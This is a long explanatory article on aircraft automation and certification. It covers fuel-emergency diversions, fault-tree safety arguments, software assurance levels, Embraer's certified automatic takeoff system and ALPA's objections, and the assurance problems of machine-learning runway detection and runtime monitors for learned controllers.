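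Storm Amy brought gusts of up to 56 knots, and the crew had loaded extra fuel, according to Sky TG24's *Aereo Ryanair atterra a Manchester con 9 minuti di carburante residuo* (2026). They had also chosen Manchester as their alternate because its forecast was better than Glasgow's. Haynes (2026), in *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds*, described the AAIB's final report, published that September.

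Windshear forced the crew to abandon an approach to Prestwick, in Scotland. They waited until another 737 had landed, tried again and met windshear at about 50 feet. They had already told controllers they would go to Manchester if this approach failed, but Manchester refused them. Under its own procedures, the airport should have accepted the flight. Its airfield controllers said the handling agent, which services aircraft on the ground, could not take it, although the decision was not the agent's to make. The AAIB could not establish how this had happened.

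The crew went to Edinburgh instead and met windshear for a third time. They now had 2,164 kg of fuel. They estimated that they would reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg, but the flight management computer predicted 300 kg. Even the crew's estimate was well below the final reserve of about 1,100 kg, so the captain declared "Mayday fuel" and headed south to Manchester. The low-fuel alerts for both main tanks came on during the flight. The computer's prediction was only 63 kg too low.

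The aircraft probably could not have gone around at Manchester, because 363 kg of fuel lasts about three minutes at go-around thrust. Staying at Edinburgh would have preserved the final reserve if the next landing had succeeded. By the figures in the example above, the aircraft would have reached the runway again with about 1,560 kg, enough for at least one more attempt after that. But the wind had just prevented a landing at Edinburgh, and the captain judged Manchester safer.

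The crew never considered Newcastle, which is about half as far from Edinburgh as Manchester is. The AAIB thought their early preference for Manchester might have influenced them. The weather at Newcastle might have ruled it out, but checking would have taken little time, and diverting there could have saved several hundred kilograms of fuel.

### Would an automatic diversion help?

An automatic system could turn the aircraft towards its alternate airport as soon as it predicted that the aircraft would land there with only its final reserve of fuel. The best case for such a system is Avianca 52, whose crew kept holding until they no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternate. A system that turned the aircraft away in time would probably have prevented the crash.

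It would have helped the other two flights less. On Air Transat 236, a prediction based on normal engine consumption would have been too optimistic while the leak continued. A system could allow for the missing fuel, but a faulty tank gauge can look the same as a leak, and the system would have to distinguish the two before diverting an aircraft in mid-ocean. The Ryanair crew tried to leave for Manchester at about the right time, but a misunderstanding at the airport hindered them. An automatic system would need to know whether each airport would accept the aircraft, which navigation databases don't show.

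A computer choosing where to divert would also need current weather, and forecasts can be wrong. In June 2013, a Virgin Australia 737 diverted from Adelaide to Mildura and found dense fog there too. The crew gave way to a Qantas jet that they wrongly believed had less fuel, missed their first approach and had to land on the second, with 15 minutes' fuel left, according to AVweb's *ATSB: 737 Lands With 1,179 Lbs. Fuel Remaining*. A computer using the same forecast could have chosen Mildura too.

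An unnecessary diversion would use up the fuel that the system was meant to protect. In the example, the aircraft begins the last part of its second approach with about 2,400 kg. Suppose the wind has dropped and the crew are about to land, but a 150 kg error in the fuel prediction makes the system divert. The aircraft would reach the alternate with 1,200 kg instead of landing with 2,400 kg, and a three-minute delay there would take it below the final reserve. A storm could also trigger the system on many aircraft at once, and identical software might send every waiting aircraft to the same few airports. Manchester had already accepted 19 diversions on the day it refused the Ryanair flight.

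Better information could provide much of the benefit while leaving the decision to the pilots. A computer could continuously list the airports the aircraft can reach with its final reserve intact, which would have shown Newcastle to the Ryanair crew if it qualified. It could warn of a suspected leak when the fuel used and the fuel remaining don't match the amount loaded. It could also send the predicted landing fuel to controllers, so that they would see an emergency like Avianca 52's even if the crew never declared one. If a reading were false, a radio call would be needed to check it, but the aircraft would stay on course.

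## How is an automatic function shown to be safe enough?

A manufacturer uses a written argument to show that an automatic function is safe enough, combining analysis, tests and evidence of careful design. Flight tests alone are not enough, because catastrophic failures must be rarer than any test programme could measure. The method works well for parts that break, but less well for design mistakes and wrong assumptions about pilots.

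### Building the argument

The main US rule is section 25.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires systems to work as intended in the conditions the aircraft will encounter, and it limits how often failures of each severity may occur. The FAA applies it to any system that a manufacturer relies on to meet another rule. For example, it covers a stall warning but not an aircraft's natural behaviour in a stall.

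Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a function that pushes the nose down when the aircraft is close to a stall. Its engineers would typically:

1. Define the intended function, including which sensors it uses, how far it may move the controls and when it must stay off.
2. List the operating conditions, such as icing, turbulence or an engine failure.
3. Work out the effect of each way the function could go wrong. It could act without cause, fail to act, act too strongly or stop without anyone noticing.
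4. Rate each effect on the scale from minor to catastrophic. The rating sets the highest acceptable probability and how strictly they must develop the software.
5. Design the system, calculate whether it stays within those limits, and look for any single cause that could defeat several parts at once.
6. Test the equipment, the software and the aircraft, and check in a simulator how pilots respond to failures.

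Two standards from SAE International, an engineering association, describe this work in detail. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. The FAA also considers other methods that manufacturers propose.

### A fault tree for an unwanted nose-down command

A fault tree starts with the event engineers want to prevent and works back to the faults that could cause it. The probabilities of these faults roughly add up if any one of them is enough to cause the event, and multiply if two independent faults must happen together.

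In this example, the function can tilt the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the elevator. An unwanted command would therefore be catastrophic, and the limit is one in a billion flight hours, or 10 in 10 billion. The failure rates are invented:

- A sensor falsely shows a high angle of attack once in 100,000 hours.
- The flight control computer sends the command without cause once in 10 billion hours, because it has two channels that check each other.

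If the function uses one sensor, either fault is enough to cause an unwanted command. Together, the faults would cause about 100,000 unwanted commands in 10 billion hours, which is 10,000 times the limit. Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a better sensor would not solve the problem.

The engineers therefore add a second sensor. The function acts only if both show a high angle of attack, and it switches off if they disagree. The part that compares the two readings can also fail, say once in a million hours, so the system tests it before every one-hour flight.

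| What could cause the command | Probability in one hour | Expected events in 10 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors read falsely high | 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| The comparison has failed and either sensor reads falsely high | 1 in a million × 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| The computer sends the command without cause | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2.2** |

The design is now well inside the limit of 10, and no single failure in the tree can produce the command.

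### Hidden faults

The second line of the table is small only because the system tests the comparison before each flight. If mechanics tested it every 1,000 hours instead, the chance that it had already failed would rise to as much as one in 1,000. That line would then grow from 0.2 to 200, far above the limit.

A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its regulations did not stop it from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure and one other fault could together cause a catastrophe. The one-in-a-billion limit does not always prevent this. Suppose the two sensors each fail once in 10 million hours, and mechanics test the comparison every 4,000 hours. The faults would be expected to combine at most 8 times in 10 billion hours, which is under the limit of 10, so the design passes. But just before each test, the comparison would have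 failed on about one aircraft in 250, and on those aircraft a single sensor fault could cause a crash.

The 2024 rule closes this gap for catastrophic combinations of two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden failure must be no more than one in 1,000, so mechanics would have to test this comparison at least every 1,000 hours. Once the hidden failure exists, the chance that a second failure causes the catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. The manufacturer must also show that adding another layer of protection is impractical.

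Any inspections the assessment depends on now go into the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in May 2010, EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the US rule took effect in September 2024.

### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the two sensor probabilities assumes that one false reading does not make the other more likely. Ice can block both sensors on the same flight, as it did on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao. A mechanic can also make the same mistake on both, or the two can share a faulty part.

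Suppose one false reading in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors. Both would then read falsely high about once in 10 million hours, instead of once in 10 billion if their faults were independent. The shared causes would make the failure rate 100 times the limit. To pass, engineers would have to reduce them to less than one false reading in 10,000.

Such a small overlap is hard to measure, so engineers look for shared causes directly. They check whether the two sensors share a power supply, and whether one burst pipe or lightning strike could reach both. They may also buy the sensors from different manufacturers, although this does not help if both designs are vulnerable to the same kind of ice.

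### What a limit on authority changes

The engineers can also make the unwanted command less harmful. Suppose the function can now tilt the stabiliser by only 1 degree in total, and the pilots can cancel up to 3 degrees with the elevator. The pilots would have to pull moderately hard on the controls, but they could keep flying and land. If simulator and flight tests confirm this, the engineers can rate the failure as major instead of catastrophic, and the limit rises from 10 to 100,000.

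| Design | Unwanted commands in 10 billion hours | Severity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, unlimited authority | 100,000 | Catastrophic | 10 |
| Two sensors, unlimited authority, no shared causes | 2.2 | Catastrophic | 10 |
| Two sensors, unlimited authority, 1% shared causes | About 1,000 | Catastrophic | 10 |
| One sensor, limited authority | 100,000 | Major | 100,000 |
| Two sensors, limited authority, 1% shared causes | About 1,000 | Major | 100,000 |

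With unlimited authority, the design passes only if the engineers are right about shared causes of failure. If its authority is limited and it has two sensors, it still passes even if they are wrong by a factor of 100. A design with limited authority and one sensor barely meets the limit, leaving no room for error in the estimated failure rate.

But the engineers have to show that the limit will hold. If the same computer fault could both cause the command and remove the limit, the failure would be catastrophic again. The limit also has to cap the total movement, which the original MCAS limit did not.

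### Software levels

The fault tree gave a failure rate for the computer's hardware but not for its software. Software does not wear out. If it contains an error, it fails every time the triggering conditions occur, and nobody knows how often that will be.

Regulators judge how carefully the manufacturer wrote and checked the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, based on the worst effect an error could have.

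| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in a decision must change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set measure |
| E | None | 0 | No set measure |

A line of code might push the nose down if the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level C, one test in which all three conditions are true is enough. Level B adds a test in which the code does not push the nose down. Level A requires at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three in which a different condition is false each time.

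These tests compare the code with its written requirements, so a program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing if a requirement is missing, such as one to check a second sensor. Reviewers have to find any missing requirements. DO-178C says that a software level does not correspond to a failure rate, so level A software is not guaranteed to fail at most once in a billion hours.

### Why not just test it for longer?

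NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that software met the extreme reliability target for life-critical systems.

If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is:

chance of no failure = e^(−λ*t*)

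To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers must run the system for about 3 billion hours without a failure. A system that failed at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. The test would take 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on 1,000. If every jet airliner in the world carried the same software and together they flew 70 million hours a year, it would take about 43 years. If the software fails once and engineers correct it, they have a new program and, strictly, must start the test again.

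Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how quickly testers find errors and project the trend forward. They concluded that reaching such low rates would still take far too much testing, because the last few errors may appear extremely rarely.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output, so that one version's error does not matter. This works only if the versions rarely fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of a million tests, far more often than independent errors would explain. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes in similar places. Showing that the versions are independent enough to meet a one-in-a-billion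 target would take about as much testing as showing directly that a single program meets it.

Their argument shows only that testing cannot measure such a low rate, not that flight software is unsafe. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But a proof cannot show that the specification is right, so a program proven to meet it could still lack the sensor check.

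### Functions with no clear boundary

Safety is easier to show for a function with a narrow job. The flare in an automatic landing lasts a few seconds and has a measurable result, so engineers can check their simulations against real landings.

A system that decides where to divert in an emergency is much harder to assess. It might have to consider weather, fuel, terrain, closed runways, sick passengers and damage that its designers didn't foresee. Ten inputs with 100 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3 million years to test at a million a second. Engineers can test a sample, but software can behave correctly on two similar inputs and fail on one between them.

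A second difficulty is that engineers must define a failure before they can count it. A flare that ends in a hard landing has failed, but experts may disagree about whether a system has failed if it chooses the second-best of three airports. Engineers usually solve this by narrowing the function, for example by letting it choose only from airports that meet fixed requirements. The problem is most severe for learned software, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules.

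### Design errors and surprised pilots

This method is better at estimating the risk from component failures than from design errors. Before Qantas 72, engineers could estimate how often an air data unit would fail, but not how often the flight control software would respond to that fault by pitching the aircraft down, because they did not know the software had this flaw.

An estimated failure rate can be far too low. Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery would vent smoke or fluid less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in nine days, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, which is nearly 400 times the predicted rate. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology, and the FAA addressed this in the guidance it issued with the 2024 rule.

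Assumptions about pilots can matter just as much. Suppose an unwanted command occurs once in 100,000 hours, and engineers assume that pilots will fail to stop it in time once in 1,000 attempts. The calculated risk is one in 100 million hours. If several alarms sound at once and the pilots actually fail one time in ten, the risk is one in a million hours, which is 100 times higher with the same equipment.

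The FAA's current guidance, which reflects the law Congress passed after the MCAS accidents, emphasises that manufacturers should document the pilot response times they assume. This lets others challenge the assumptions, but someone still has to test them with ordinary crews who do not know which failure is coming.

The objection is a good reason not to read the calculated probability as a prediction of how often accidents will happen, but a weaker reason to abandon the method, which exposes weak points and requires engineers to judge how bad each failure would be. The most dependable parts of the argument need no exact probability, such as the ban on catastrophic single failures and a physical limit on how far a function can move a control.

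### Embraer's automatic takeoff

Regulators are now applying these methods to a new function. On 30 November 2026, the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer announced that its national regulator, ANAC, had certified an automatic takeoff system for the E195-E2 jet. Embraer says this is the first such system on a commercial aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*). The company first called it the Embraer Enhanced Takeoff System, or E2TS.

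On other airliners, a pilot raises the nose by hand at the rotation speed, which the crew have calculated beforehand. The table, based on Airways' *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff* and Charpentreau's *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (2026), shows how the work changes with automatic takeoff.

| Stage | What the pilots do | What the system does |
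|---|---|---|
| Start | Move the thrust levers to the takeoff position | Engages |
| Along the runway | Steer along the centreline | Helps with the rudder |
| Rotation | Monitor the speed | Raises the nose at the rotation speed |
| Initial climb | Monitor the climb | Controls pitch, bank and direction |

The crew can still intervene when using Embraer's automatic takeoff system, according to AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*. The system does not taxi the aircraft or decide to depart.

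The benefit of automatic takeoff is mainly commercial. Pilots differ in when and how quickly they raise the nose, so takeoff calculations include a margin for that variation. The E195-E2 is also long, and its tail can hit the runway if the nose rises too far. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* explains that software can rotate the aircraft more consistently, which lets it use some of that margin to carry more weight. Embraer estimated in 2024 that this could add 250 to 500 nautical miles of range at airports with short runways or obstacles. Its announcement, quoted in DeGeurin's *Planes already fly themselves. Computers can help them take off now too* (2026), promised airlines "improved profitability" as well as better performance.

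### The special conditions

US takeoff rules assume that a pilot raises the nose. For example, manufacturers must show that if an engine fails and the pilot raises the nose 5 knots too early, the aircraft needs no more than the normal engine-out takeoff distance. An automatic system makes different errors, which come from its sensors and tolerances.

When a new feature does not fit the existing rules, the FAA can write special conditions for that design, which become part of the basis for certifying it. The FAA (2013) did this for automatic brakes on an earlier Embraer jet. Embraer applied to add the takeoff system in December 2021, and the FAA published its proposed conditions on 27 October 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, they would require Embraer to show that:

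- after an engine failure, the takeoff distance stays within the figure in the flight manual, even with the largest expected error in the system
- with both engines working, such an error adds no more than 1% to the distance
- the system does not make the aircraft fly unsafely, including when the crew have set the trim wrongly.

On a takeoff that needs 5,000 feet, 1% is 50 feet. An aircraft at 140 knots covers that in about a fifth of a second, so the system has little room for error.

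These distance limits apply to a system working within its tolerances. Embraer still has to assess failures, such as the system raising the nose far too early or not at all, under section 25.1309.

ANAC adopted its own special condition in September, and Charpentreau notes that ANAC could apply the same requirements to other aircraft. The Brazilian approval does not allow airlines to use the system in the US. Avelo, a US airline that has ordered 50 E195-E2s, named the system as one of its reasons for choosing the aircraft.

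### The pilots' union objects

On 27 November, the last day for comments, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) told the FAA that it opposed the proposal. *Pilots' Union Opposes Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the letter, in which Captain Christopher Sidor argues that the system turns the pilot into a monitor when "rapid, skilled intervention may be required". The union questions whether airlines need the system and writes that "no supporting data" backs the claim that it improves safety. It wants the FAA and Embraer to show first that a safety problem exists and that the system measurably reduces it.

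That request goes beyond what certification normally requires. Manufacturers may add a function just to save money, as long as they show that it is safe enough. ALPA has a stronger case for requesting evidence behind the safety claim, because Embraer uses that claim to promote the system. More consistent rotation could well prevent some tail strikes, but that benefit has to outweigh any new failures the system introduces.

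The union also wants pilots to be able to override the system immediately and to get both a visible and an audible alert if it fails. Both requests are reasonable because much of the system is flight control software, which the requirement for a quick disengagement control does not cover, and because a crew would have only a second or two to notice that the nose had not risen.

ALPA also asked how the system would handle windshear and engine failures. Embraer designed it to keep working after an engine failure, according to Air Data News, and ANAC observed tests in crosswinds. Windshear is harder to handle because the airspeed can suddenly rise or fall just as the system is calculating when to raise the nose.

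Its most important technical request is that Embraer meet the takeoff requirements with both manual and automatic rotation. Suppose an airline uses the system to load an extra tonne of fuel on a short runway, and the system fails at the rotation speed. The pilot then has to raise the nose by hand, and the extra weight has reduced the margin for manual flying. The failure might be major if the aircraft could still take off safely, but it could be catastrophic if not, and the system would then have to be far more reliable.

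The proposed arrangement also has a possible common cause of failure, because one error could affect both the system and the pilots' check on it. The system raises the nose at the rotation speed, and Airways reports that the pilots use the same speed to check that it has done so. If that speed is wrong, the system could raise the nose at the wrong moment while everything looks normal to the crew. In February 2026, an FAA order required operators of this aircraft family to adopt a new version of the electronic flight manual because of an inconsistency in its takeoff calculations. A second, independent calculation of the rotation speed would give the pilots a better check.

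## Can a machine-learning component be given control?

A machine-learning component can in principle be given control, but as of December 2026 no regulator appears to have certified an airliner steered by one. Airbus has landed a test aircraft using software trained to recognise runways in camera images. The difficulty is showing that such software also works in conditions missing from its training images.

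### Why learned software is harder to certify

In conventional software, engineers write a requirement, write code to meet it and trace each piece of code back to it. In machine learning, a training program derives a rule from examples. To build a runway detector, engineers collect thousands of images in which the runway is marked. The detector is usually a neural network, a program with a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the marks.

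The training images therefore define part of the requirement. An engineer can write that the system must find runways in daylight, but the network's behaviour depends on which images represent daylight. If none of them shows a snow-covered runway, the software may fail to find such runways even though the written requirement covers them.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, says that existing software guidance is inadequate because engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to higher-level requirements. The usual tests of whether each statement in the code has been run don't help much either, because a network does much the same arithmetic on every image. A single image can run almost every statement in the program but reveal very little about how the network will handle the next one.

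A network also produces an answer for images unlike any it was trained on, and the answer may depend on the wrong feature. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained runway detectors on images from five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other sources.

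The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before certification, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can retrain a fixed model on new flight data, but must show that each new version is safe. If models learn in service, two aircraft could soon respond differently to the same runway, and neither would have the version the regulator approved. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. The landing systems described below use fixed models.

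### From a camera image to a position

Camera-based landing needs neither radio beams nor, directly, satellite signals. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, describe the first part of the process, and Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, describe how the result joins the aircraft's other sensors:

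1. A camera takes an image of the ground ahead.
2. A neural network draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box.
3. A second network marks the runway's four corners.
4. Conventional software looks up the corners' real coordinates and calculates where the camera must be to see them in those places.
5. A filter combines this position with satellite, inertial, radio altimeter and radio beam data.
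6. The autopilot steers from the combined position.

Small errors in the third step can have large effects. Bougacha and colleagues' images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so the apparent size of a runway is:

width in pixels = 887 × runway width / distance

A runway 45 metres wide appears 6.7 pixels wide from 6,000 metres away. If the network overestimates its width by one pixel, and the software calculates distance from width alone, the result will be about 5,200 metres. Guidance that combined this distance with the correct height from the altimeter would place a three-degree descent path about 130 feet too low and steer the aircraft down to it. At 1,000 metres, the same one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by only 24 metres.

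Real systems use all four corners of the runway, but they are still sensitive to small errors. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate that errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach.

| Where the error enters | Example | Independent check |
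|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fog hides the runway | Visibility reported by the airport, or the pilots' own view |
| Runway detection | The network boxes a parallel runway | Satellite position compared with the runway the crew selected |
| Corner detection | The far corners are too close | The runway's known shape |
| Position calculation | The camera has shifted in its mount | Position from satellites or radio beams |
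| Filter | The camera's position gets too much weight | A second calculation without the camera |
| Guidance | The autopilot accurately follows a wrong position | Radio altimeter height compared with the height expected there |

### Checking the corners

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation for the corner-detection step. Four corners give eight image coordinates, but the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra measurements let the system test whether the corners are consistent with each other.

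The software finds the camera position that best fits all four corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and compares the result with the network's output. It rejects the measurement if the differences are too large given the network's reported uncertainty. In one test, the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the check clearly distinguished these cases from normal ones.

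The check doesn't detect the error if all four corners are wrong in the same way. For example, if the network accurately marks a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit the expected shape. Only an independent position measurement or a pilot could reveal that the aircraft is lining up with the wrong runway.

The reported uncertainty also matters in the filter. A simple filter weights each source by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose the satellite position puts the aircraft on the centreline, with an uncertainty of 5 metres, and the camera system puts it 20 metres to the right. If the camera system reports an uncertainty of 20 metres, the combined position is 1.2 metres to the right. If it reports 1 metre, the combined position is 19 metres to the right, and the autopilot steers left to correct an error that may not exist. A better filter would reject a measurement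 that disagreed this much, but it would still need a reliable second source.

### What the tests show

Airbus began its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, ATTOL, in June 2018. The project made more than 500 flights before it ended in 2020. About 450 only collected video, and six tested automatic flight, each with five takeoffs and landings. ATTOL showed that the idea could work, but 30 landings are far too few to show that it was safe enough for passengers.

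The DragonFly project continued the work from November 2020 and also tested emergency diversions. Another project, Auto'Mate, used similar cameras and software for mid-air refuelling. Optimate followed in 2023, at first with an A350 cockpit mounted on a road vehicle. It is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. In June 2026, Airbus said its landing application was still in research and "far from commercial certification".

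Published research helps explain why.

| Research | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valentin and colleagues, 2025 | 1,261 images, already cropped around the runway | Typical corner errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network |
| Bougacha and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated images with 53,610 runways, in ideal weather | Detection score of 0.97 out of 1, or 0.81 when the box had to fit more closely |
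| Valentin and colleagues, 2026 | 47,472 simulated images, already cropped | Median corner error of 1.9 pixels, mean of 4.4 |
| Klushyn and colleagues, 2026 | A tenth of more than a million real images, by day and night | Reported uncertainty matched corner errors well, but not in a separate test in fog |

In the 2026 corner-detection study, the mean error was 1.6 pixels on the training images and 4.4 on the test images. The researchers consider the median of 1.9 acceptable and attribute the higher mean to difficult images, such as those where something hides part of the runway. But a landing system also has to handle difficult images, and half of the images had errors above 1.9 pixels, close to the level at which position errors can reach hundreds of metres.

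The simulated tests leave out much of a real landing. Bougacha and colleagues' operating conditions end 280 metres before the runway, so they exclude the flare and touchdown. They also exclude night and bad weather, because some of the image sources cannot show them.

The Airbus team's dataset is much closer to service conditions. Its cameras recorded approaches from about 6,000 metres out until touchdown. But its million images amount to far fewer than a million independent tests, because many come from the same approach. If a camera took 10 images a second, an approach at 140 knots would produce about 830, and the whole dataset would represent only about 1,200 approaches.

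The most worrying result came from a foggy approach to Charlotte, in the US. The model failed in several frames, and its reported uncertainty did not reliably increase. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a filter could then give the camera too much weight. They recommend adding other ways to detect unfamiliar conditions.

Engineers could put a statistical margin around the network's output. Suppose they find that widening the box it draws around the runway by 12 pixels includes the whole runway in 95% of a separate set of images. The method Zouzou and colleagues use turns this into a guarantee for new images, provided they come from similar conditions. The guarantee would not cover fog if the separate images were all clear, and a landing without other protection needs a rate far above 95%.

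Another approach is to monitor the network's internal features. Valentin and colleagues (2026) identified 512 features and used 34 of them to tell whether an image contained a runway. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. This is promising, but the images without a runway were crops that left out all four runway corners. Recognising those is probably easier than recognising a foggy image in which the network has placed the corners slightly wrong.

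### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance limits the harm a learned component can do, so engineers do not have to prove that it is always right. A typical design works like this:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, calculates a command.
2. A simple monitor predicts where the aircraft would be after following that command for a moment.
3. If the aircraft could still recover safely from there, the command goes through.
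4. If not, a switch blocks the command and connects a simple backup controller, which levels off or climbs.
5. The complex controller gets control back only once the aircraft is well clear of the limit, so that control does not keep switching between the two.

Engineers write the monitor, switch and backup as conventional software and verify them as strictly as the danger requires. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system uses a similar method, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller.

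### A 1,000-foot limit

Suppose a learned controller must never take an aircraft below 1,000 feet. As on the F-16, the monitor has to allow for the height lost in the recovery:

height lost = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the descent rate, *t* is the delay before the backup takes effect and *a* is the upward acceleration in the pull-up. The table assumes a delay of 2 seconds, an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared (a gentle pull-up at 1.25 g) and a safety margin of 50 feet.

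| Descent rate (feet per second) | Lost during the delay (feet) | Lost in the pull-up (feet) | Monitor must switch at (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 25 | 1,115 |
| 40 | 80 | 100 | 1,230 |
| 80 | 160 | 400 | 1,610 |

Doubling the descent rate quadruples the height lost in the pull-up, so no single switching height suits every descent. A monitor that always switched at 1,610 feet would be safe in all three cases, but it would interrupt many gentle descents that posed no danger.

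At 40 feet per second, the aircraft should level off at 1,050 feet, with the margin intact. Several mistakes could take it below the limit:

| What goes wrong | Lowest height (feet) |
|---|---|
| The monitor waits until the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet | 820 |
| The monitor checks only every 5 seconds | As low as 850 |
| The altimeter reads 280 feet too high | 770 |
| The learned controller steepens the descent during the 2-second delay | 938 |

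In the last case, the controller pushes down at 8 feet per second squared until the backup takes effect. Engineers can allow for this by designing the monitor for the worst command the controller could give. The altimeter error is the same size as the one on the A320 approaching Paris in 2022. A more careful calculation would not remove this error, so the monitor needs another source of height.

The guarantee also holds only if the backup can fly the recovery. An aircraft that is already too slow may stall if it pulls up at 1.25 g, so the monitor has to check speed as well as height.

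### Applying it to a landing

A fixed minimum height cannot protect a landing, because the aircraft has to reach the ground. The monitor could instead check that the aircraft stays within a narrow corridor towards the runway, and the backup could fly a go-around if it leaves the corridor. For this check, the monitor needs a position that does not come from the camera.

At an airport with an instrument landing system, the radio beams can provide a check on the camera, but the aircraft could then land without the camera. At an airport without beams, the obvious check is satellite navigation, but jamming or spoofing could remove that check just when the camera is most useful. Inertial sensors and the radio altimeter could still catch a sudden jump in position or a descent that is much too low, but they would be less likely to catch a small sideways error that builds up slowly.

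The monitor must also avoid rejecting good landings. If it wrongly rejected one approach in 100, an airline making 1,000 camera-based landings a day would have about 10 unnecessary go-arounds. Loosening the monitor's limits would reduce that number but let larger errors through.

Runtime assurance therefore suits tasks with a clear limit and a safe alternative, such as staying above a minimum height in cruise. It helps less near the runway, where there is little time to switch and the independent check must be almost as accurate as the camera.

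### Where the rules stand

EASA (2026) groups AI systems into four levels according to the human's role. The examples here show how runway recognition might fit.

| Level | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without influencing decisions | Sorting landing videos after the flight |
| 1 | Assists a person | Marking the runway on a display while a pilot flies |
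| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Steering the approach while pilots supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing with nobody able to take over |

The levels describe how people and the system share the work, not how dangerous a failure would be. A misleading runway display at level 1 could still cause an accident if a pilot followed it in fog.

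EASA published guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. Its next draft (EASA, 2026) adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA accepted comments on the draft from June to 12 August 2026.

In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the November specifications as a proposal.

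The FAA has no separate certification rule for AI. In its roadmap, the agency expects the general requirements for aircraft systems to be adequate for fixed models, but calls for new ways of showing that a model meets them. It works out the details with each manufacturer and wants to begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Camera-based landing would come late, because a position error near the ground could be catastrophic. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned a policy asking manufacturers to disclose any use of AI early in a project.

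Both regulators could eventually use a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. Their committee has worked on AI since 2019 and opened a draft of the standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, for consultation in August 2025. At that time, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an SAE International and EUROCAE presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

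### Has a regulator approved any learned function?

There appears to be no public record of a regulator approving a neural network to steer a certified airliner. The nearest example is ACAS X, the successor to the traffic collision avoidance system TCAS. According to the FAA's roadmap, the ACAS X standards replaced rules designed for particular scenarios with risk models "developed through machine learning".

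For ACAS X, computers work out the best response to a huge number of possible encounters in advance and store the results in fixed tables. In flight, the equipment only looks up the response to the current situation and does not learn. Engineers can test these tables directly, so ACAS X is a weak precedent for a network that has to interpret camera images.

### Language models in the cockpit

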